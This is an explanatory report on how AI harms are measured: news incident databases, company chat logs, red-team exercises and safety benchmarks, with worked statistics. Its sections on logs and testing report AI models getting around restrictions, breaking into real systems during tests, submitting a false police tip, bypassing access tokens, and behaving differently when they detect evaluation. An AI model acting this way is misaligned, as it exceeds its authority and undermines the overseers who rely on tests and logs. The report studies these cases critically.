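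Much less is known about harms reported only in languages other than English. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extended the comparison to 27 countries and found that harms to society got the most coverage and environmental harms the least. But both studies used only articles in English. For India, for example, they include English-language newspapers but not the news read by the much larger Hindi-speaking public. Both also left out articles behind paywalls. In the six-country study, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected.

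Some foreign-language coverage reaches the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* includes an incident about Meta's collection of data on children, with one source in Greek. It also includes complaints from independent Turkish news outlets that changes to Google's search algorithm had cut their traffic by 60% to 80%. As journalists, these victims were much better placed to get attention than a Turkish shopkeeper who lost customers in the same way.

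### What researchers have concluded from incidents

Many studies treat these databases, or the news itself, as a sample of AI harm. Their conclusions about which harms can happen are usually sound, but their percentages often depend on which harms reached the news.

An early example is *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), in which Marchal and colleagues examined about 200 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Faking a person's likeness was among the most common tactics, and most cases required little technical skill. These findings were useful because much of the debate at the time concerned sophisticated attacks. But news coverage is more likely to pick up a deepfake, which has to reach an audience to work, than a criminal's use of a model to write malicious software, which the criminal has every reason to hide. The study could therefore show that simple misuse was common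 in the news, but not that sophisticated misuse was rare. Its cases also involve an earlier generation of tools.

Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers read each case and recorded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Malicious use played a part in 198 incidents (40%), far more than the 56 in which a model generated false information as if it were fact. Most of the victims had not used the AI system. They included companies that lost money to video calls that impersonated their executives and people whose faces appeared in pornography.

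The finding that most victims are not users supports the practical point that making a chatbot more accurate does nothing for someone whose face another person puts into a fake video. But the finding depends heavily on the source. A deepfake leaves public evidence, while a user whom a chatbot misleads about a tax form may never mention it to anyone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that slow harms such as addiction and isolation, which would fall mainly on users, are unlikely to show up in the databases. They also expect under-reporting of AI use that people hide at work or university, and of problems that companies find during development.

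Li and colleagues contrast their result with an analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, who found that AI mostly harmed the people using it. They attribute the difference to generative AI, since Velázquez and colleagues looked at all kinds of AI. That is plausible, but the two studies also classified incidents differently. Velázquez and colleagues used language models, while Li and colleagues worked by hand and assumed the worst when a report did not include the outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

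### Incidents and company filings

The most ambitious of these studies, *Whose Risks Count?*, examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI causes. Companies listed in the United States must describe their important risks in regular filings. The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For each incident, they checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in its earlier filings and whether it did so in its next filing.

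For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. They reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases.

The finding that companies had failed to disclose the risk in half of the incidents depends on which incidents reached the databases. Only 169 of the 1,901 were harms to society, and companies had failed to disclose the risk for 165 of them. If the news had covered ten times as many of these harms, and the same proportion had been undisclosed, the overall undisclosed share would have been 71% instead of 50%, with no change in any company's behaviour.

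The contrast between system failures and harms to society is more reliable, because it would not arise just from reporters covering one kind more than the other. It also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had already disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures but none of its harms to society, and Microsoft had done so for 60% and none. Selection within each category could still affect the contrast. Reporters may prefer system failures that also worry investors, such as fatal crashes, and companies are more likely to have warned about those.

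Matching incidents to company filings removed most cases of malicious use. They made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that remained, partly because the news often didn't name any organisation behind the AI. The study therefore provides little evidence about scams, although they are among the most common incidents in the databases.

The matching also favors companies, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Alphabet's filing of January 2024, for example, mentions harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, privacy and cybersecurity in a single sentence. The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026, but some of that drop may be due to longer lists of risks rather than better warnings.

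### What the databases are good for

News databases have the obvious advantage that anyone can read them. A researcher who doubts an entry can check the articles behind it, which is impossible with most company records. News databases also cover nearly every kind of AI and harm. A record of car crashes is more complete, but it won't include a new type of fraud, which a news database may pick up within days.

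The articles also show what happened after an incident. Each incident in the AI Incident Database has between 1 and 58 reports, which often cover later lawsuits, apologies and calls for new laws. Richards and colleagues argue that the database is most valuable as a record of these responses. Its founders wanted engineers to learn from each other's failures, as they do in aviation, but news reports seldom contain enough technical detail for that.

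Richards and colleagues instead looked at who responded to incidents. Only 48 of 962 incidents had an official response on record. Having an obvious company to blame did not seem to make a response more likely. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people produced some of the strongest demands for legislation. Such comparisons still depend on which incidents the database holds and whether its editors tagged the responses, but they do not require knowing how common each harm is.

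### Testing the lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues also claim that the databases give a reasonable lower bound for most harms. They argue that so many harms go unreported that the true number must be higher than the recorded one, even if some entries are duplicates.

Their own search of the OECD monitor for American cases of self-harm involving chatbots shows why this needs care. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but many were duplicates or composite stories, meaning articles about a general pattern instead of one event. Removing both left three individual cases. For 2024, eight entries came down to one case. The number of entries rose almost tenfold while the number of distinct cases tripled, and with so few cases even the tripling could be chance.

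The number of entries is still a lower bound only if enough cases go unreported. With 77 entries for three cases, the entries would outnumber the real cases if the news covered more than about 4% of them. News coverage of a very private harm may well fall below that, and the lower bound would hold. Deaths in driverless cars nearly always make the news, so even two entries per death would put the count well above the true number. The lower-bound claim is therefore safest for hidden harms, but the count for those may be so far below the true number that it tells us little.

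Composite stories can inflate a count in another way. In the AI Incident Database, the same search found 12 entries for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of those conversations came from two composite entries, one of which covered OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. But a user who shows such signs has not necessarily received a harmful answer. The lower figure is not a useful minimum, because it depends on a model's interpretation of an article about a company's estimate.

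A safer lower bound would count distinct cases that someone has checked and leave out composite stories and unsupported allegations. Even then, comparing the lower bounds for two harms would not show which is more common, because reporters may have missed far more cases of one than the other.

### Harms that make the news and harms that do not

News-based incident databases over-represent harms that are sudden, new and easy to illustrate, especially deepfakes of well-known people, car crashes and shocking chatbot answers. They also over-represent large American companies and events that English-language reporters can easily follow. A long court case can add to the imbalance by producing new entries in the OECD monitor at each stage.

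Incident databases built from news coverage under-represent slow harms such as dependence on chatbots, biased decisions that show up only in statistics, and routine failures that are no longer news. They are also likely to miss harms in countries with little English-language coverage, and harms that the victim, the user or the company would rather keep quiet. A family that loses its savings to a cloned voice may be too embarrassed to talk to a reporter, and a company that finds a dangerous fault before anyone outside notices has little reason to publicize it.

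## Conversation logs and other platform records

AI companies hold evidence of many harms that never reach a newspaper. If a man spends three weeks persuading himself, with a chatbot's help, that his neighbours are spying on him, the company has every message, even if he never complains and no reporter hears about it. Platform records also include transcripts of the company's own tests. Unlike a news database, they show how many people used the chatbot in a given week, so the company can estimate how often a problem occurs.

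### From conversations to a percentage

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of chats, so companies use AI models to do most of the reading. They usually start with a sample of conversations. A small model filters out those clearly unrelated to the harm being studied, and a stronger model grades the rest against written definitions. People label some of the conversations by hand to check the models' work. The companies then publish the totals and keep the conversations private.

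Mistakes can happen at every step. For instance, the cheap model may discard a relevant chat, or the stronger one may misclassify a novelist's draft as a suicide note.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates of this kind. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also 0.15%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first two percentages correspond to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

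These are estimates of how many users were in distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some. To estimate harm, an analyst would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. In its post, OpenAI reports only that answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm became about 65% less common after an update, without giving the rate before or after. If the updated model fails 1% of the 1.2 million people, that is 12,000 people a week, and if it fails 10%, it is 120,000.

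The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, a third of the weekly figure for users, even though the definition for messages was broader and included implicit signs. The weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. Assuming that the same users were active all year, the share showing signs of suicidal planning during the year would be 0.15% if the same people showed them every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week.

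A harm rate per output can be misleading for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rate of getting around restrictions as under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds during a long task. If a task takes 500 completions, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that the agent gets around a restriction in nearly 5% of tasks.

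### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, described their method in much more detail than OpenAI did. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values.

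One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The study calls false beliefs "reality distortion". In a mild case, a chatbot might leave a wrong statistic uncorrected, while in a severe one it might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion.

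That is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but only by coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness in a given week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude might have misled someone, whether or not that person was ill.

The researchers validated the grades by comparing them with human ratings, and more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's. This is an easy test on a four-level scale, because a model that answered "mild" every time would fail only when the human chose "severe". The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model separates severe cases from moderate ones, and the 0.076% figure depends on that distinction.

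The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. If it kept the same share of those with severe reality distortion, the true figure would be about 0.084%.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice seldom return to tell it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the grader may also have flagged harm where there was none. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, not the grader's mistakes.

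The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 personal conversations a day, 8% of which have this potential, and 900,000 coding conversations, 0.5% of which do. The overall rate is 1.25%. If the number of coding conversations doubles, the overall rate drops to 0.9%, even though the personal conversations are as risky as before.

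Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up from users more often than average, so a company that searched only poorly rated conversations would miss many of them. But users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to them, because the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

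### The trouble with counting rare events

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 0.07%, or 7,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. The company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the real cases. Its specificity is 99.9%, which means that it correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else. (These error rates are invented.)

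The classifier flags 6,300 of the 7,000 real cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,993,000 users, which adds 9,993 false alarms. Only 39% of the roughly 16,300 people it flags are real cases, and a small change in specificity would change that share greatly.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,300 | 99,930 | 6% | 1.06% |
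| 99.9% | 6,300 | 9,993 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 6,300 | 999 | 86% | 0.07% |

False alarms also hide trends. With a specificity of 99.9%, the number of flags would rise by only 39% if the true rate doubled. If the company instead improved the specificity to 99.99% while the true rate stayed the same, flags would fall by 55%, and outsiders could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the chatbot had become safer.

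A company that knows its error rates can subtract the expected false alarms, but measuring a specificity this high takes a lot of hand labelling. If people checked 1,000 ordinary users, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag one on average, and none about 37% of the time. They could not use this check to distinguish it from a classifier that raised a tenth as many false alarms. A second, more careful review of everyone flagged would remove many of the false alarms but would not recover the 700 real cases that the classifier missed.

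OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. In its post, it does not report its detection system's error rates or say whether it corrected the percentages for them. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging the quality of ChatGPT's answers, not whether users were ill. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that later figures may not be comparable. A drop in its figure for suicidal planning to 0.10%, for example, could be due entirely to a stricter definition.

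### What is not in the logs

A chat log ends when the user stops typing. Sharma and colleagues found people who asked Claude for ready-to-send romantic messages, including emojis and timing. Some later wrote that they regretted sending them, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". For most of the others, the log does not show whether they sent the message or what the recipient thought of it.

Privacy rules limited the researchers to examining one conversation at a time. Someone who opens a new chat every day to ask about one small decision may look fine in each one, even if they have stopped deciding anything on their own.

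Logs are especially poor evidence about people harmed by someone else's use of AI. A scammer might ask a chatbot to translate a friendly message, and the log would look like any other translation. The pensioner who then sends the scammer money may never have used a chatbot. If a teenager makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no AI company has a record of it.

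Companies also leave out some of the traffic they do have. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they thought Claude should not empower such users. That makes sense in a study of disempowerment, but it means their figures don't measure the overall rate of harmful conversations. The study also covered only the consumer product, not the services that other businesses build on Claude.

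The company also decides which harms to define. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Its post has no percentage for eating disorders, for example, so a reader cannot tell whether they come up more or less often than mania.

Rare problems may also disappear when a company publishes summaries. To protect privacy, a company can group similar conversations and describe only the larger groups. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 synthetic conversations containing planted private details. A rule against publishing groups of fewer than 25 conversations, combined with removing identifying details, stopped all the leaks that the test could measure. But the rule also cut the published groups from 54 to 32. The missing groups were small and held only about 7% of the planted details. A new kind of harm would probably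 start in a group that small.

### Bans, threat reports and the effort of looking

Some AI companies publish the number of accounts they have banned, as well as threat reports describing scams, hacking campaigns and propaganda operations they found and stopped. Both depend partly on how hard the company looked, just as the number of recorded drug crimes depends partly on police patrols.

The number of bans can rise while fraud falls if a better detector catches a larger share of fraudulent accounts. A scammer who opens a new account after each ban may also be counted several times.

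Ban counts also mix harm done with harm prevented. If a company bans one scammer who has already robbed 40 people and another who has only made a first request and robbed nobody, each adds one to the total. Threat reports are much better evidence of how criminals use AI because they describe what the accounts were doing. But the company chooses which cases to describe, and only from those it caught. Both sources miss skilled groups that avoid detection.

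The number of incidents a company finds in its own test records can depend on how thoroughly it searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which Anthropic discovered only while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

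Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

More searching had raised the count by a third, but a later search more than 3,000 times as large as the first found no new incidents. This is fairly good evidence that few such incidents remain undiscovered in those records. It is not conclusive, because a search with only a 70% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

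### Cars that send data home

Makers of cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human keeps watch, also differ in how much they can see of their cars' crashes. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required these makers to report certain crashes that happen while the system is on or within 30 seconds of its use, such as those that kill someone or set off an air bag.

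A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars over a remote link, while others may have to wait for the owner to complain. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone.

The early reports also described the car much better than the people in it. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer may know at once that an air bag has gone off but not whether anyone was hurt. Only 98 of the first 392 crashes reported included information about how serious they were. Chat logs have a similar weakness, since they record the chatbot's answer but usually not its consequences.

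A remote link helps only if the company uses it to look for crashes. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, federal investigators found that Ford collected remote data to evaluate its BlueCruise system but had not designed the link to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when the investigators contacted the company a month later. Consumer Reports wants the rules to require companies that can monitor their cars to look for crashes and report them.

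A later version of the order also dropped some of its reporting requirements, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

### A false tip about a murder

An AI company can also hold the record of an incident for months without noticing the incident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

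Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened.

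The site had a copy of the tip, but nothing had alerted the police to it or to AI's role. No user could complain, and reporters had no story until Anthropic came forward. The case could enter the public record only through the company's own logs. Because of the delay, a count made in September would have missed the case, so the most recent months in such records tend to look safer than they were.

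Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around a fee or access token to reach data. Anthropic reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. This is easy to believe of a tip that went to spam, but other cases are harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but withholding the names leaves the public dependent on the company's judgement of how serious each case was.

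### Why companies publish, and why they may not

A company that searches its logs carefully will find more problems than one that does not look. If it publishes the numbers, journalists and lawyers can quote them, while a less careful competitor has no numbers for them to quote. But publishing can also earn trust and draw attention to improvements. OpenAI opened the post containing its prevalence estimates by reporting that poor responses had fallen by 65% to 80%.

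OpenAI's estimates of user distress are more believable than the improvement it reported, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning. The improvement makes the company look good, and OpenAI itself defined what counted as a poor response. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, but the 65% figure for everyday traffic used an earlier version of GPT-5 as its baseline. The clinicians' result therefore supports the claim that the new model was better, but does not confirm the exact size of the improvement.

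Figures that companies never release are harder to adjust for. If companies publish a rate only when it is low enough that they are comfortable sharing it, the average published rate will be too low, even if each one is accurate.

Still, outsiders have no good substitute. They can study collections such as WildChat, which contains chats that users agreed to share, but they cannot tell from these how often something happens across a whole service. Car regulators have a similar problem despite their legal powers. NHTSA says manufacturers do not currently report their figures for vehicles on the road and miles driven to the agency.

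*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a legal duty to disclose severe AI incidents, similar to the US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies. Such a duty would reveal more cases, but outsiders could not calculate a rate from them unless companies also had to disclose usage figures. For now, a company's estimate is often the best measure of how common something is in its own traffic, provided the company explains its definitions and error rates.

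### Harms that companies can and cannot see

Platform records over-represent harms that a company has already defined and that show up in the words of a single conversation, such as explicit talk of suicide. They also over-represent failed attempts at misuse. If someone asks for malicious software and the chatbot refuses, the request stays in the log and may still lead to a ban.

Conversation logs and other platform records under-represent harm to people who were not using the system, especially victims of fraud and sexual deepfakes. They also under-represent everything done with models that people run on their own computers. They capture emotional dependence better than news databases do, because a company can search for it before anything dramatic happens, but a search of single chats will miss much of it. Biased decisions are difficult to detect in these records because the company that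 built the model often does not know whom the bank or employer using it rejected.

Some harms are hard to find even when the whole conversation is in the log. If a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine and they thank it and leave, a classifier that relies on signs of distress or complaint will not flag the conversation.

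## Red-team findings and safety tests

A pharmacist who tested that chatbot would spot the wrong dose at once, without anyone having to take it first. Red teams look for failures this way. A red team is a group of people, or increasingly of AI models, that deliberately tries to make a system behave badly so that its makers can fix it. The US military was using the name by the 1960s for teams that modelled what the Soviet Union might do, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

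Companies also run safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that every model receives in the same form. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience on Microsoft's red team to explain that benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure only harms that someone has already defined. They add that red-teaming takes much more human effort but can uncover new kinds of harm.

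### What a finding proves

If a tester gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm, a single transcript proves that it can do so but doesn't show how often it does. The rate could be one conversation in 50 or one in 50 million. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that even after they find a prompt that produces a harmful response, they may not know how likely it is to do so again or which other prompts would have the same effect.

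Repeating a test gives some idea of how often a harm occurs. Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias with prompts such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This gives a rate for each prompt, but estimating how many biased pictures the product creates would also require knowing what its users ask for.

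Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it to cause harm. The exercises also rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing people's success rate at a dangerous task when they use AI by their success rate without it. If 12% of people succeed with a chatbot, the ratio is 1.2 when 10% succeed with ordinary tools and 12 when only 1% do. A red team that looked only at the chatbot's answers could report the same finding in both cases.

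### Who tests, and for how long

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six early exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some teams were made up of invited experts, some of crowdworkers or people at a public event, and some of language models. In two exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

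A time limit can greatly distort red-team findings. Suppose a tester needs two minutes to get an insult out of a chatbot and 40 minutes to get a convincing but dangerous treatment plan. A 40-minute session can produce 20 insults or one treatment plan. Someone who counted the findings would conclude that rudeness was the chatbot's main problem.

Instructions also affect which harms testers find. Testers given a list of risks will mostly find the risks on it, while testers given vague instructions may spend their time on problems that have little to do with how people use the product. Using language models as testers can also leave harms undetected. In the exercises that did this, a separate program labelled which replies were offensive, and it had been trained on existing dialogue datasets that covered only some kinds of offence.

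The team also needs relevant expertise and access to the finished product. Microsoft's testers brought in specialists because neither they nor an AI judge could reliably assess answers about subjects such as medicine. They recommend testing both the model and the product built on it, because the same model is much more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping someone write a story.

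In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly say that red-team results depend on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

Some red-team findings also go unpublished. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Companies may have good reasons to withhold examples, since publishing them can help attackers. But they are most likely to withhold findings about areas such as national security, so the public record probably under-represents the most dangerous findings.

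### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Many red teams summarise their work as an attack success rate, and readers compare these rates between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons often mean little.

Despite its name, the rate usually counts goals instead of individual attempts. A goal might be to get help with a phishing website, and the testers may count it as achieved if any of their attempts works. The result then depends heavily on how many attempts they make:

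chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a tester who tries 50 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 392 times has a 98% chance. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it allowed its own method 392 responses per goal and the rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

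The choice of prompts also affects the results. Another study tested several models on 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that a helpful answer to only one would clearly break it. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers the harmless prompts looks less safe than one that refuses them.

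Someone must also decide which answers are harmful, and this judge is often another AI model. Its mistakes affect the measured rate as follows:

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers wrongly flagged

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

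| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge more readily labels its answers harmful. Something similar happened with a real system, Anthropic's early model Claude 2.1. Two judges often misclassified its distinctive way of responding safely as harmful behaviour, but they rarely made this mistake with other models.

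Attack success rates are still useful when the conditions match. If a company tests a model before and after a fix, with the same goals and number of attempts, a large drop probably means the fix worked against those attacks. The company should also check that the judge's error rates have stayed the same, since a fix can change the style of the answers.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

A company may report that its model gave no harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses old, simple statistics to show that how much this proves depends on the number of trials.

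AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model passes all of them, and treat each prompt as an independent trial. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − failure rate)^520 = 0.05

The upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.57%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 0.58%. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day would fail 5.8 million times a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

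The next table shows how likely a model is to pass all 520 trials at different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 520 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% | Failures per billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 | 10,000 |

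Kaur uses such figures both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would almost never pass AdvBench, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But it provides almost no evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, and a catastrophic harm could matter even if it were that rare.

The trials are usually not independent either, because benchmark designers often write several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1%.

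Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not say how many were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have drawn one to five harmful responses, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

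A skilled red team can give stronger evidence than a long list of prompts, but only if someone has measured how good the team is. For example, a team might break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model that had a 50% chance of being unsafe, that chance falls to 10%. If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable models, the chance would fall only to 40%, because the team would fail almost as often on unsafe models as on acceptable ones. Kaur recommends testing the team on a model known to have the flaw, and notes that companies often have such models but almost never report the result.

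### Test prompts and real use

Even the bound of 0.58% would apply to real traffic only if the prompts were a random sample of it, which they are not. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. They may still resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

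Test prompts differ from everyday requests, so a test can overstate or understate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. Testers choose hard prompts, so the failure rate in everyday traffic may be much lower than in the test. But a chatbot could refuse all 520 of a benchmark's requests for help with crimes and still give bad advice to one in 20 people who ask about combining medicines. If the benchmark contains no questions about medicines, its score would not reflect that problem.

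Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. It is worrying that the benchmarks didn't detect this change, because people who want comfort from a chatbot may prefer the warmer version.

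Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, which makes a test that finds no harmful behaviour less reassuring. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

Testing only in English can also miss failures that occur in other languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave a small open-weight model the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. None of the English responses was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 responses in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). These figures are rough, since by the rule of three the English result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4%. The 375 responses are also less informative than 375 independent ones would be, because they answer translations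 of the same 75 requests. Software did the translating and an AI model labelled the responses, so some of the 35 may be errors.

Microsoft's testers got a more encouraging result, finding that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch in models given safety training only in English. The two results are compatible, because models usually learn from far more text in those three languages than in Yoruba. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training text need further study.

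A translated benchmark still omits any harm its authors didn't think of. Gaikwad argues that automated red-teaming has the same limitation, since software can search a list of harms faster than people can but won't identify what the list is missing. Someone who knows the local slang, politics or religion might identify those gaps. Medicine had a similar problem with pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

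### What developers expect and what gets recorded

Red teams and benchmark designers start from an idea of what could go wrong, so it is useful to compare such ideas with recorded harms. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* using model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. They looked for statements about risk in about 460,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compared these statements with a collection of risks from academic research and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database.

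| Type of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
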